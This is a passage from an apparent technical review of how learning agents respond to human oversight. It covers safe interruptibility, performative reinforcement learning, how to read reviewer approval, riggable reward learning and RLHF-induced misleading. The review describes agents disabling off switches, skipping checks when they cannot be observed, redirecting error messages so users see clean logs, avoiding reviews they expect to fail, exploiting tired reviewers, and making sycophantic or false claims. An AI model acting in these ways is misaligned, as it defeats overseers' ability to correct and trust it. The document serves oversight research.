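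Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be preferable because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer. This argument assumes that the overseer keeps catching the attempts and that someone then corrects the reward. A human overseer who has to block the same action hundreds of times may start to miss it, and an agent trained with either algorithm will not have learned to stop trying.

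Ignoring replaced actions can be harmful, however, when the agent's own choices cause the replacement. In a second environment, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which a random action replaces its choice 90% of the time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can sometimes prevent both failures by recording one kind of intervention as a replaced action and the other as an ordinary change of state, but this requires deciding in advance which interventions the agent should learn from.

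It is unclear how far these results apply to agents built on language models. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the overseer tended to substitute whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies mostly chose the worst action, which led the overseer to substitute better ones, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left explaining REINFORCE's behaviour to later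 work.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), had already proved a result of this kind for interruptions, in which an overseer presses a button to temporarily hand control to a backup policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Formally, for any rule for when to interrupt and any backup policy, there must be a schedule of interruption probabilities, rising towards 1, under which the agent's own policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task.

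A two-state example shows why some algorithms fail this test. In the first state, the agent can get a reward of 0.9 and stay, or get 1 and move to the second state. There it can get 1 again, but the overseer may force it to take an action with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.5, always staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and always choosing the reward of 1 is worth 2 if the overseer never interrupts. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second plan is worth at most 1.75. Plain Sarsa learns from the actions that occur, including forced ones, so it comes to prefer staying in the first state, where the overseer never interrupts. Q-learning still values the second plan at 2, so the interruptions don't lead it to avoid the second state.

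The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state while relying more and more on its best estimates. An overseer who always interrupted at the same point could prevent this, because the agent would never learn what lies beyond it, so the button must sometimes fail. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press works at step t with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a press would fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the agent less chance to explore. Even rare failures may be unacceptable for actions that cannot be undone.

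Orseau and Armstrong explained their result by the fact that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the best policy while following a different one. Langlois and Everitt showed that this is not the dividing line. Virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and still ignores interruptions, because it updates on the action its policy selects. (Orseau and Armstrong's own repaired version of Sarsa makes the same change.)

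Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so capability alone does not give an agent an incentive to resist being stopped. But their argument assumes that the designers have given the agent the right reward for its task. They also left open whether policy search could be made safely interruptible, and ordinary policy search was not safely interruptible in Langlois and Everitt's experiments.

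### When deployment changes the environment

An overseer can also allow the agent's actions but change their consequences. After a new version of a coding agent comes out, for example, its users may write standing rules, reject more plans or interrupt more often. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models this by letting the transition and reward functions depend on the deployed policy. The earlier definitions of stable and optimal still apply, except that the environment, rather than the data, now depends on what is deployed.

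Mandal and colleagues show with a single state and two actions that stable and optimal policies can differ. For an overseen agent, the actions could be writing a progress note and continuing to work. Suppose that when the agent writes notes a fraction θ of the time, a note earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and a working step earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, because a well-informed overseer is easier to work with but gets tired of notes. Whenever θ is above zero, working earns more than writing, so an agent that treats these rewards as fixed will stop writing notes and earn 0.5 per step. If it wrote notes a quarter of the time, it would average 0.525 per step, because the higher reward for working would outweigh the lower reward for writing notes.

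Perdomo and colleagues pointed out that retraining resembles reinforcement learning in which an agent collects data under one policy and then works out the best policy offline. The sequential case is harder than ordinary performative prediction because a change in transitions also changes which states the agent can reach and how often it reaches them. The agent's data also come only from situations its current policy leads to, so they may contain little about how the overseer would respond in other situations.

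Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the agent pays a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. If S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to changes in the agent's behaviour, the weight on the penalty must satisfy

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

This condition is very strong. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to exceed about two million, while the agent's total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if the reward per step is at most 1. An agent under such a penalty would spread its time as evenly as it could over states and actions and largely ignore its task. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so retraining might converge with a much weaker penalty, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Performative Reinforcement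 Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal, 2024) extends the result to environments that a fixed set of features can describe even if the number of states is unlimited, where a bound that grows with S would be useless.

### Reaching the optimum, or settling for less

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) introduced the first method proved to reach a performatively optimal policy in a manageable amount of computation. The method deploys slightly altered versions of the current policy, measures how well each does in the environment it creates, and shifts the policy towards the versions that did better. In the small model with k = 0.5, retraining settles at a boldness of 2/3. If a developer deployed versions 0.1 above and below that level and waited for the overseer to adapt to each, the bolder version would earn about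 0.18 and the less bold one about 0.25. The method would therefore reduce boldness, towards the true optimum of 0.5.

In Chen and Huang's simulation, the method did better than repeated retraining. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to the policy, that every policy visits every state reasonably often, and that a bonus for varied behaviour outweighs the environment's response. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as the fourth power of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many. This may be feasible in a simulator, but with human overseers each evaluation would mean releasing a version and waiting for people to get used to it. With a complacent overseer (k = −0.4), the same comparison at the stable level would favour the bolder version, so the developer would deliberately move towards weaker oversight.

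Another approach is to drop the requirement of a smooth response and accept a mixture of policies. Farina and Perdomo showed that in performative prediction, a suitable learner can produce a stable mixture however people respond. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, finds that this only partly holds when the agent acts over many steps. A mixture is locally stable if no change in behaviour looks worthwhile at the states the agent already visits. Global stability also counts the states that a different policy would reach. Mandal proves that a simple learner can get as close as desired to local stability whatever the environment's response, even an abrupt one, but a globally stable mixture may not exist.

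Mandal's counterexample can be read as a series of checkpoints. Suppose an agent has to pass ten of them and picks one of two working styles at each. The style the overseer favours always passes, and the other fails 20% of the time. The overseer favours the same style at all ten checkpoints, whichever makes the agent's current policy do worse. An agent that picks at random passes each checkpoint with probability 0.9, and all ten about 35% of the time. Suppose its policies lean very slightly one way or the other, so that each style is favoured in half of its recorded sessions. Changing style at a single checkpoint would gain nothing on average. Using the same style at all ten would have succeeded every time in the half of the sessions where that style was favoured and 11% of the time in the rest, an average of about 55%.

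Judging by its records, the agent therefore always seems to have reason to change its policy. But if it used the first style throughout, the overseer would favour the second, and the agent would succeed only 11% of the time. The apparent gain exists only if the overseer's behaviour stays fixed. Without global stability, a naive planner will always find a policy that looks better than its present one, even though switching may not be a real improvement.

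Mandal proves approximate global stability if the transitions always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed rule. The gap is at most γ·ε_P/(1 − γ)³, plus a term that shrinks with training. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the first term is 9, and the highest possible total reward is 10. Mandal also proves that a learner with limited experience can't avoid some gap, but the lower bound is only about 0.011 for these numbers. For long tasks, the two bounds therefore rule out little of the possible range.

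### When the overseer reacts to the policy itself

An overseer can respond to an agent's policy before the agent acts. For example, a company might test an agent on sample tasks and set its permissions according to the results. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case, in which rewards and transitions depend directly on the agent's action probabilities. It examines what happens to a value-based learner, such as Q-learning or Sarsa, that keeps estimating the value of single actions in such an environment.

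Suppose an overseer gives a coding agent one test each morning, which the agent cannot tell apart from real work. If the agent runs the full set of checks on its code, it gets wide permissions for the day, worth 10 to it. On the day's real task, skipping the checks saves effort worth 5. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy runs the checks. Its expected payoff is 10p when it runs them and 10p + 5 when it skips them, so the policy as a whole earns

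p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of running the checks, p | Payoff when it runs them | Payoff when it skips them | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to run the checks every time. But a value-based learner compares actions, and at every value of p, skipping the checks has a payoff 5 higher than running them, so it learns to skip. As it skips more often, it fails more of the morning tests, and the payoffs of both actions fall. It ends at p = 0 with a payoff of 5, half of what the best policy would give it. Bell and colleagues use these payoffs for a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory about someone who faces an accurate predictor.

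A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. In the example, always skipping is ratifiable. Always running the checks is not, because an agent with that policy could get 15 by skipping, which is more than it gets by running them. Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In the long run, the agent must choose the actions with the highest estimated values, and whenever its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true values under that policy. If the agent settled on a policy that used an inferior action, its estimate for that action would eventually fall below its estimate for a better one, and it would move away from the policy.

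A ratifiable policy is, in effect, a performatively stable one, since each is the best policy in the environment it creates. The two definitions can differ only at states the agent never reaches. The audit example is therefore another case where the stable policy is far from optimal, even though the learner never retrains in separate rounds. Ratifiable policies exist whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities. An overseer who judges an agent from a random sample of its behaviour would meet this condition, because a small change in the policy changes the likely test results only slightly.

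A learner may still fail to find the ratifiable policy. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death visits one of two cities, and the agent survives only if it goes to the other. Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent's policy does. Choosing each city half the time is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy. A common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random trials, so it almost always favours one city heavily. It can never settle on an even split, and the city it favours keeps changing.

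Learners that give similar probabilities to actions with similar estimated values often do better. In a version of the two-city problem with unequal payoffs, Bell and colleagues found that such a learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem where it almost surely never settles, because what it learns near the only ratifiable policy moves it away again. Sometimes the long-run share of each action settles even though the policy does not. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is larger than the reward for winning, even the shares appeared to keep cycling, over longer and longer periods, though Bell and colleagues could not prove this.

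Learning the value of whole policies would avoid the trap in the audit example. Bell and colleagues mention this possibility but leave open how practical it is. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares policies by their worst plausible outcome. It chooses the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles only problems in which the state does not change.

The overseer's reasoning also matters if the reward comes from the overseer's judgement. Oesterheld (2019) shows that an agent trained to maximise an overseer's score is guided by both the decision theory it uses to choose actions and the one the overseer uses to evaluate them. In the audit example, an overseer who treats the day's permissions as already settled would give a higher score for skipping the checks, while one who treats skipping as evidence that the agent will fail future tests might give a lower score.

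### What each algorithm takes as fixed

The small model allows a rough comparison of these algorithms, although none of the papers tested them on it. The result depends on how scrutiny affects the agent. If the overseer acts only by replacing actions, Q-learning leaves scrutiny out of its estimates, which amounts to setting s = 0 and choosing a boldness of 2. If scrutiny lowers the agent's rewards, Q-learning includes scrutiny in its estimates but, like retraining, treats its current level as fixed.

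| Learner | What it takes as fixed | Resulting failure | Boldness, k = 0.5 | Boldness, k = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa, when the overseer replaces actions | Its chosen actions will take effect | Keeps attempting what the overseer blocks | 2 | 2 |
| Empirical Sarsa, when the overseer replaces actions | Its present action will take effect, though later ones may not | Avoids states where the overseer steps in, or has no solution | Not applicable | Not applicable |
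| Retraining or value-based learning, when scrutiny changes rewards | The current environment will stay the same | Settles on a stable policy that may be poor, or never settles | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Whole-policy search | Nothing about the overseer, if each trial is long enough | Gains an incentive to change how the overseer responds | 1/2 | 5/2 |

(Empirical Sarsa differs from Q-learning only when there are later steps to plan for, and the small model has none.)

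Whole-policy search is the least bold method and earns the most reward when the overseer is watchful. With a complacent overseer, it is the boldest, and its boldness of 5/2 reduces scrutiny to zero. In the first row, Q-learning has no incentive to lower scrutiny, but a complacent overseer's scrutiny still falls from 1 to 0.2 at a boldness of 2.

The result of whole-policy search also depends on how long each trial lasts. If an overseer takes weeks to adapt and each trial lasts an hour, the search measures every policy against the same level of scrutiny. It then misses how scrutiny responds to the policy, as retraining does, and would settle at 2/3 or 5/3 like the learners in the third row.

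## Reading approval as independent evidence

When a developer approves a naive agent's plan, the agent may treat the approval as independent evidence that the plan is good, even if its earlier requests had tired the developer or its summary had determined what the developer saw. The agent then becomes more confident in the plan than the evidence justifies.

### How much one approval shows

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose 2% of an agent's requests are dangerous and the reviewer approves 99% of the safe ones. If the reviewer catches a fraction c of the dangerous requests, the share of approved requests that are dangerous is

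0.02·(1 − c) / (0.02·(1 − c) + 0.98·0.99).

The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and the auto mode classifier.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests caught | Approved requests that are dangerous | Rejected requests that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 89% | 0.23% | 64% |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 1.75% | 22% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.92% | 9% |

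Approval by the classifier cuts the risk to about a ninth, while approval by a tester late in a session barely changes it. A rejection from the same tester is still a real warning. The 2% and 99% are assumptions, and the true figure for safe commands matters a great deal. If testers late in a session also refused 5% of safe commands, their approval would be no evidence of safety.

An agent that mistakes a tired reviewer for one who catches 89% of dangerous requests will estimate the risk that an approved request is dangerous at 0.23%, when it is more than eight times higher. The actual risk may then grow, because an agent that trusts the review has less reason to check its own work. If the agent becomes careless and 5% of its requests are dangerous, a request approved by the tired reviewer has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous.

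### Fifty approvals from one habit

Repetition makes the error much worse. Suppose an agent uploads its logs to the same outside server in fifty requests, there is a 2% chance that this is harmful, and the reviewer approves every time. If each approval were an independent judgement with a 13.6% chance of catching the harm, the probability that the upload is harmful would fall to about 1 in 44,000. But if the reviewer decided once and then approved the rest by habit, the other 49 approvals add no evidence and the probability is still 1.75%. Even if the agent sees only a 10% chance of such a habit, it should put the risk at about 0.28%, more than a hundred times higher than if the approvals were independent.

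In Anthropic's experiment, each tester saw only one dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers caught it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether every real reviewer has a small chance of catching each dangerous command, or whether a few reviewers catch all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, fifty approvals from the same person are little more evidence of safety than one.

A second reviewer does not guarantee independence either. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Asking the original reviewer to confirm a decision may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare pieces of text and secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so a reviewer might sincerely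 confirm an approval they never gave.

Silence is even weaker evidence, because an overseer who isn't watching is also silent. Suppose a user lets an agent run without prompts, watches a quarter of the time, and while watching judges as well as the average tester in the table. The user will stop 3.4% of dangerous steps and 0.25% of safe ones, so a step that goes uninterrupted is dangerous 1.94% of the time. The agent may even have caused the silence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software and redirects the error messages away from the log, so the user sees a clean log and has nothing to object to.

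### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Some agents learn their goals from feedback, so a mistake about where the feedback came from can give them the wrong goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. They define a learning process as a rule that takes the agent's history h (everything it has done and observed) and assigns each candidate reward function R a probability of being the right one.

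A learning process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that for every history

P(R | h) = the sum, over all environments μ, of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can then affect how much it learns about its environment, but not which reward function is right. A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent would learn, taken over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows. If the agent can change that average, the process is riggable, and the agent can bias its learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

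In one example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. Banking would bring a reward of 10 if it is the right career, and medicine would bring a reward of 1 if it is the right one. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as the goal.

| What the child knows about the parents | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Uninfluenceable |
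| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Even chance of each | Even chance of each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, the child can't shift the odds, but the choice of parent still matters whenever the parents disagree. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child becomes certain of banking by asking the mother or of medicine by asking the father. No fixed fact about that family could make both conclusions right, so the process is influenceable.

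Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and so the same best policies, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gains when its opponent wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

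Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it gave banking and medicine equal weight, so it went straight for the banker's money and expected a reward of 4.9. Scored by the answer it had avoided hearing, it earned −0.1. An overseen agent could similarly avoid a review it expects to fail.

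This agent understands how its learning process works and exploits it. A naive agent wouldn't choose a parent to get a particular answer, but it would still mistake the answer for a fact about the world. For example, a coding agent that sends its plans to whichever reviewer replies fastest may conclude that users want quick fixes, when it has only learned what hurried reviewers accept.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, as they can under most oversight. They show that designers can make any process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. In one version, the goal is whatever people would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. Uninfluenceable processes, however, require designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

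### When approval rises and correctness does not

Developers make a similar mistake when they train a model on approval as if it were an independent measure of quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed the result in an early experiment. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on a prediction of people's ratings. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the answers within three minutes and the programs within ten. Training raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but barely changed correctness. In one version of the reading task, among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training,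 the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

The programming task shows how this can happen without any intention to mislead. Evaluators usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors, but overseers of AI agents are often short of time too.

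Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, later measured how such approval harms the people who give it. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from a language model playing the customer, then tested them with 200 people who could learn about a product's hidden features only by asking the assistant. Some people used an assistant trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and others used one trained on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out.

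| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before people learned the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after they learned it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the buyer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants earned almost the same approval at the moment of choice, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either.

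Approval from real users can mislead in the same way. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly to attract the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, while its score on a separate model of helpfulness fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some users got a farewell mid-conversation.

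*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings and did not use them as a direct training target. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and then rated the final answer, so a model trained to predict their ratings scored long answers higher than questions. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to stop asking its overseer what they want, because a missing rating was treated as disapproval.

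The effect of such training depends on what people reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse models that agree with a user's false belief. If a share p of a model's answers agree before training, weak training changes that share by approximately

β · p · (1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β is the strength of training. For example, if p is 0.5, β is 0.5 and agreeing earns 0.4 more on average, agreement rises by about 5 percentage points. A model that agrees only 2% of the time would change by less than half a point.

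In tests with public reward models, agreeing with the user scored higher than correcting them on 30–40% of prompts. Shapira and colleagues then had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others. Approval can therefore make a model more truthful on prompts where raters reward corrections, but the developer has to find out which prompts those are.

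None of these experiments tested an agent that asks for permission to act, and nobody has measured how strong the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn of would be in such agents.

### Misreading approval and seeking it

An agent that misreads approval has a false belief about how often approved requests are safe, whereas an agent that seeks approval has a reason to obtain it whether or not the request is safe. Both may send a dangerous request to a tired reviewer, but they should react differently to learning that the reviewer now misses 95% of dangerous requests. If the agent that misread the approvals cares about safety, it would check its own work more carefully. The agent that seeks approval has no such reason to take more care, and might use the news to choose when to ask.

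*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on which of these results from training. The study compared what shopping assistants told customers with what they appeared to believe, before and after training for immediate satisfaction. It estimated their beliefs from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. When a model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The models' estimates of the truth changed much less than their claims, so false beliefs learned from approval were not the main problem.

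This looks more like seeking approval than misreading it, although it doesn't show that the models planned to win it. Training may have made pleasing claims more likely. If so, the misreading happened in training, which counted each approval as evidence of a good answer. Better information about its overseer would not correct such a model, because its beliefs were not the main problem.

### What an agent would need to know

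An agent can still learn from approval it has influenced if it models how that approval came about. An agent that knew its reviewer's catch rate had fallen to 5% would learn little from the reviewer's approval, but it would correctly put the risk after approval at 1.92%.

Feedback about goals allows a similar correction. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the person believed the AI had done. The paper cites an experiment in which evaluators praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs would infer that they valued grasping, and would not learn to hold the hand in front of the ball.

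An invented example shows how much this can recover. Suppose an overseer gives a rating of 9 to a clean installation log and 0 to a log with a visible error. An agent that takes the ratings at face value will conclude that a failure with hidden errors is worth 9. Now suppose it knows that the overseer, on seeing a clean log, believes there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded and a 10% chance that errors are hidden. The rating then means that

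9 = 0.9 · (value of success) + 0.1 · (value of a hidden failure).

If a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, it is worth 0 and success is worth 10. But the rating is equally consistent with success being worth 8 and a hidden failure 18, in which case the agent should hide errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the person's beliefs, a learner cannot tell two sets of values apart if their differences average out under those beliefs. A learner that modelled the person's beliefs found the best policy in three of four toy cases where ordinary training chose a poor one, though one of the three was luck. When the feedback does determine the person's values, small errors in the model of their beliefs cause only small errors in the values the learner infers.

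These results assume a person who interprets the same evidence the same way every time. An overseer who grows tired or trusting will interpret it differently over time, so the agent would need to know how its own conduct affects that interpretation, which is part of the response function. To interpret a single approval, the agent would also need to know what share of the requests it submits are dangerous, how often this overseer approves dangerous and safe requests at this point in the session, what the overseer saw, and whether earlier approvals came from the same habit as this one.

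An agent cannot tell from approvals alone how well a reviewer catches dangerous requests. If 2% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who catches all of them and approves 99% of the rest approves 97% overall, the same rate as Claude Code's users. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random also approves 97%. To tell the two apart, someone has to compare their decisions with what the requests did, or test them on requests already known to be dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that developers should train on approval only if they audit it against independent measures of how well people are overseeing. The usual accuracy checks may not reveal the problem. When Wu corrupted between a sixth and a third of the preferences used to train a reward model, the useful signal fell by half but the model's measured accuracy hardly changed.

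## Whether experience exposes the mistake

A naive agent sees its overseer's decisions every day, but it may not discover its error. Whether it does depends on how much its own policy varies and on whether its model of the overseer allows for a response to the agent's behavior. Training can also lead an agent to exploit the overseer's response without understanding it.

### Beliefs that fit everything the agent sees

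With k = −0.4, retraining brings the naive agent's boldness to 5/3, where it expects scrutiny of 1/3 and observes 1/3. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each party does what is best given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs, although they may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the idea to work by Battigalli in 1987 and by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993.

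Suppose the agent considers every response of the form s = c + k·a. As long as its boldness a stays at 5/3, it learns only one point on the line. The true response (c = 1, k = −0.4) fits this evidence exactly, but so do an overseer who never responds (c = 1/3, k = 0) and a watchful one (c = −0.5, k = 0.5).

However, an agent would act differently depending on which of these beliefs it held. If it takes scrutiny's response into account, it expects its payoff to change at the rate 2 − a − s − k·a per unit of boldness, which is −5k/3 at this point. The rate is zero only if k is zero, so only the false belief that scrutiny is fixed gives the agent no reason to change its boldness, which would give it evidence about k. An agent that believed in any other value of k would change its boldness, see how scrutiny changed and have a chance to correct itself.

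### What small variations would reveal

An open-minded agent would need only a little random variation in its boldness to discover its mistake. Suppose it alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below its usual boldness, and stays at each level long enough for the overseer to adapt. Scrutiny is then 0.293 at the higher level and 0.373 at the lower one. The difference in scrutiny divided by the difference in boldness is −0.4, which is k.

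Real scrutiny would also vary for other reasons, which makes small experiments slow. If it varies by chance from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent needs about 50 weeks at each level of boldness before the difference in scrutiny is twice its standard error. If the agent varies its boldness by 0.5 in each direction, it needs only two weeks at each level, but it would spend half of that time at a boldness of 2.17, where scrutiny falls to 0.13.

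A naive agent whose model doesn't include k would learn nothing from either experiment. It believes scrutiny is a constant plus noise, so it can learn only the constant. When scrutiny is a little lower in bold weeks and a little higher in cautious ones, the agent treats the difference as noise. After 100 weeks of small variations, its estimate of the constant is still 1/3, with a standard error of about 0.02, and it chooses 5/3 again with more confidence.

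Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed a theory of learners like this one, whose models cannot represent the truth. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest to the truth that its model allows. For a single agent, the distance of a candidate model θ from the truth is

K(θ) = the sum, over all actions a, of m(a) · E[ln(Q(s | a) / Q_θ(s | a))].

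Here m(a) is how often the agent takes action a, Q gives the true probabilities of what it then observes, Q_θ gives the model's probabilities, and E is the average under the true probabilities. If the noise has a normal distribution with a known spread, the closest constant is the average scrutiny. The naive agent at 5/3 is therefore in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, with or without the small variations.

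The weights m(a) depend on the agent's own conduct, so a different policy can make a different wrong belief fit best. When the agent started out cautious, the best-fitting constant was 1, and at a boldness of 5/3 it is 1/3. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the player's model could represent the truth but the evidence does not distinguish it from the alternatives. More experimentation can correct that player's beliefs, but it may not help a player whose model excludes the truth.

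### A seller who tries every price

An agent can try every available action repeatedly and still not notice its influence. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes a monopolist who offers one unit per period at a low or a high price. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist believes that sales depend only on the current price.

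| Price | After a sale | After no sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% |

Always charging 2 would earn the monopolist 1.33 per period in the long run. But whenever it tried a price of 3, it would sell 47% of the time and earn 1.4, so it would conclude that the higher price was better. As it charged 3 more often, it would make fewer sales, and each missed sale would make the next sale less likely at either price. It ends up charging each price half the time. It then sees from its records that a price of 2 sells in 60% of periods and a price of 3 in 40%. Both earn 1.2, so the monopolist sees no reason to change.

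Those same records contain the evidence against the monopolist's model. After a sale, the next attempt succeeds 70% of the time, but after a missed sale, only 30%. The monopolist overlooks this pattern because, under its model, it has no reason to compare the two rates. The same numbers could describe a coding agent choosing between modest and bold requests to an overseer for whom approving is a habit.

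The direction of the error also varies. The monopolist can overcharge because it ignores the future sales that a high price loses, but Esponda and Pouzo find that for some probabilities of a sale it charges too little. A high price works relatively well just after a sale, and a monopolist that averages over all periods does not account for this.

A learner with the wrong model can also find an influence that does not exist. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor whose student performs well or badly by chance. A better performance usually follows a bad one, so an instructor who criticises bad performances and doesn't allow for chance will conclude that criticism works. An agent that sends a long apology after each unusually harsh review could conclude that apologies make its reviewer less harsh.

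### Suspecting that the model is wrong

An agent might know that its model of the overseer is approximate. Formenti's paper studies such players and distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. An agent faces risk if it is sure that scrutiny averages 1/3 but cannot predict today's scrutiny. It faces ambiguity if it doesn't know which average is right, and misspecification if it suspects that no fixed average is right.

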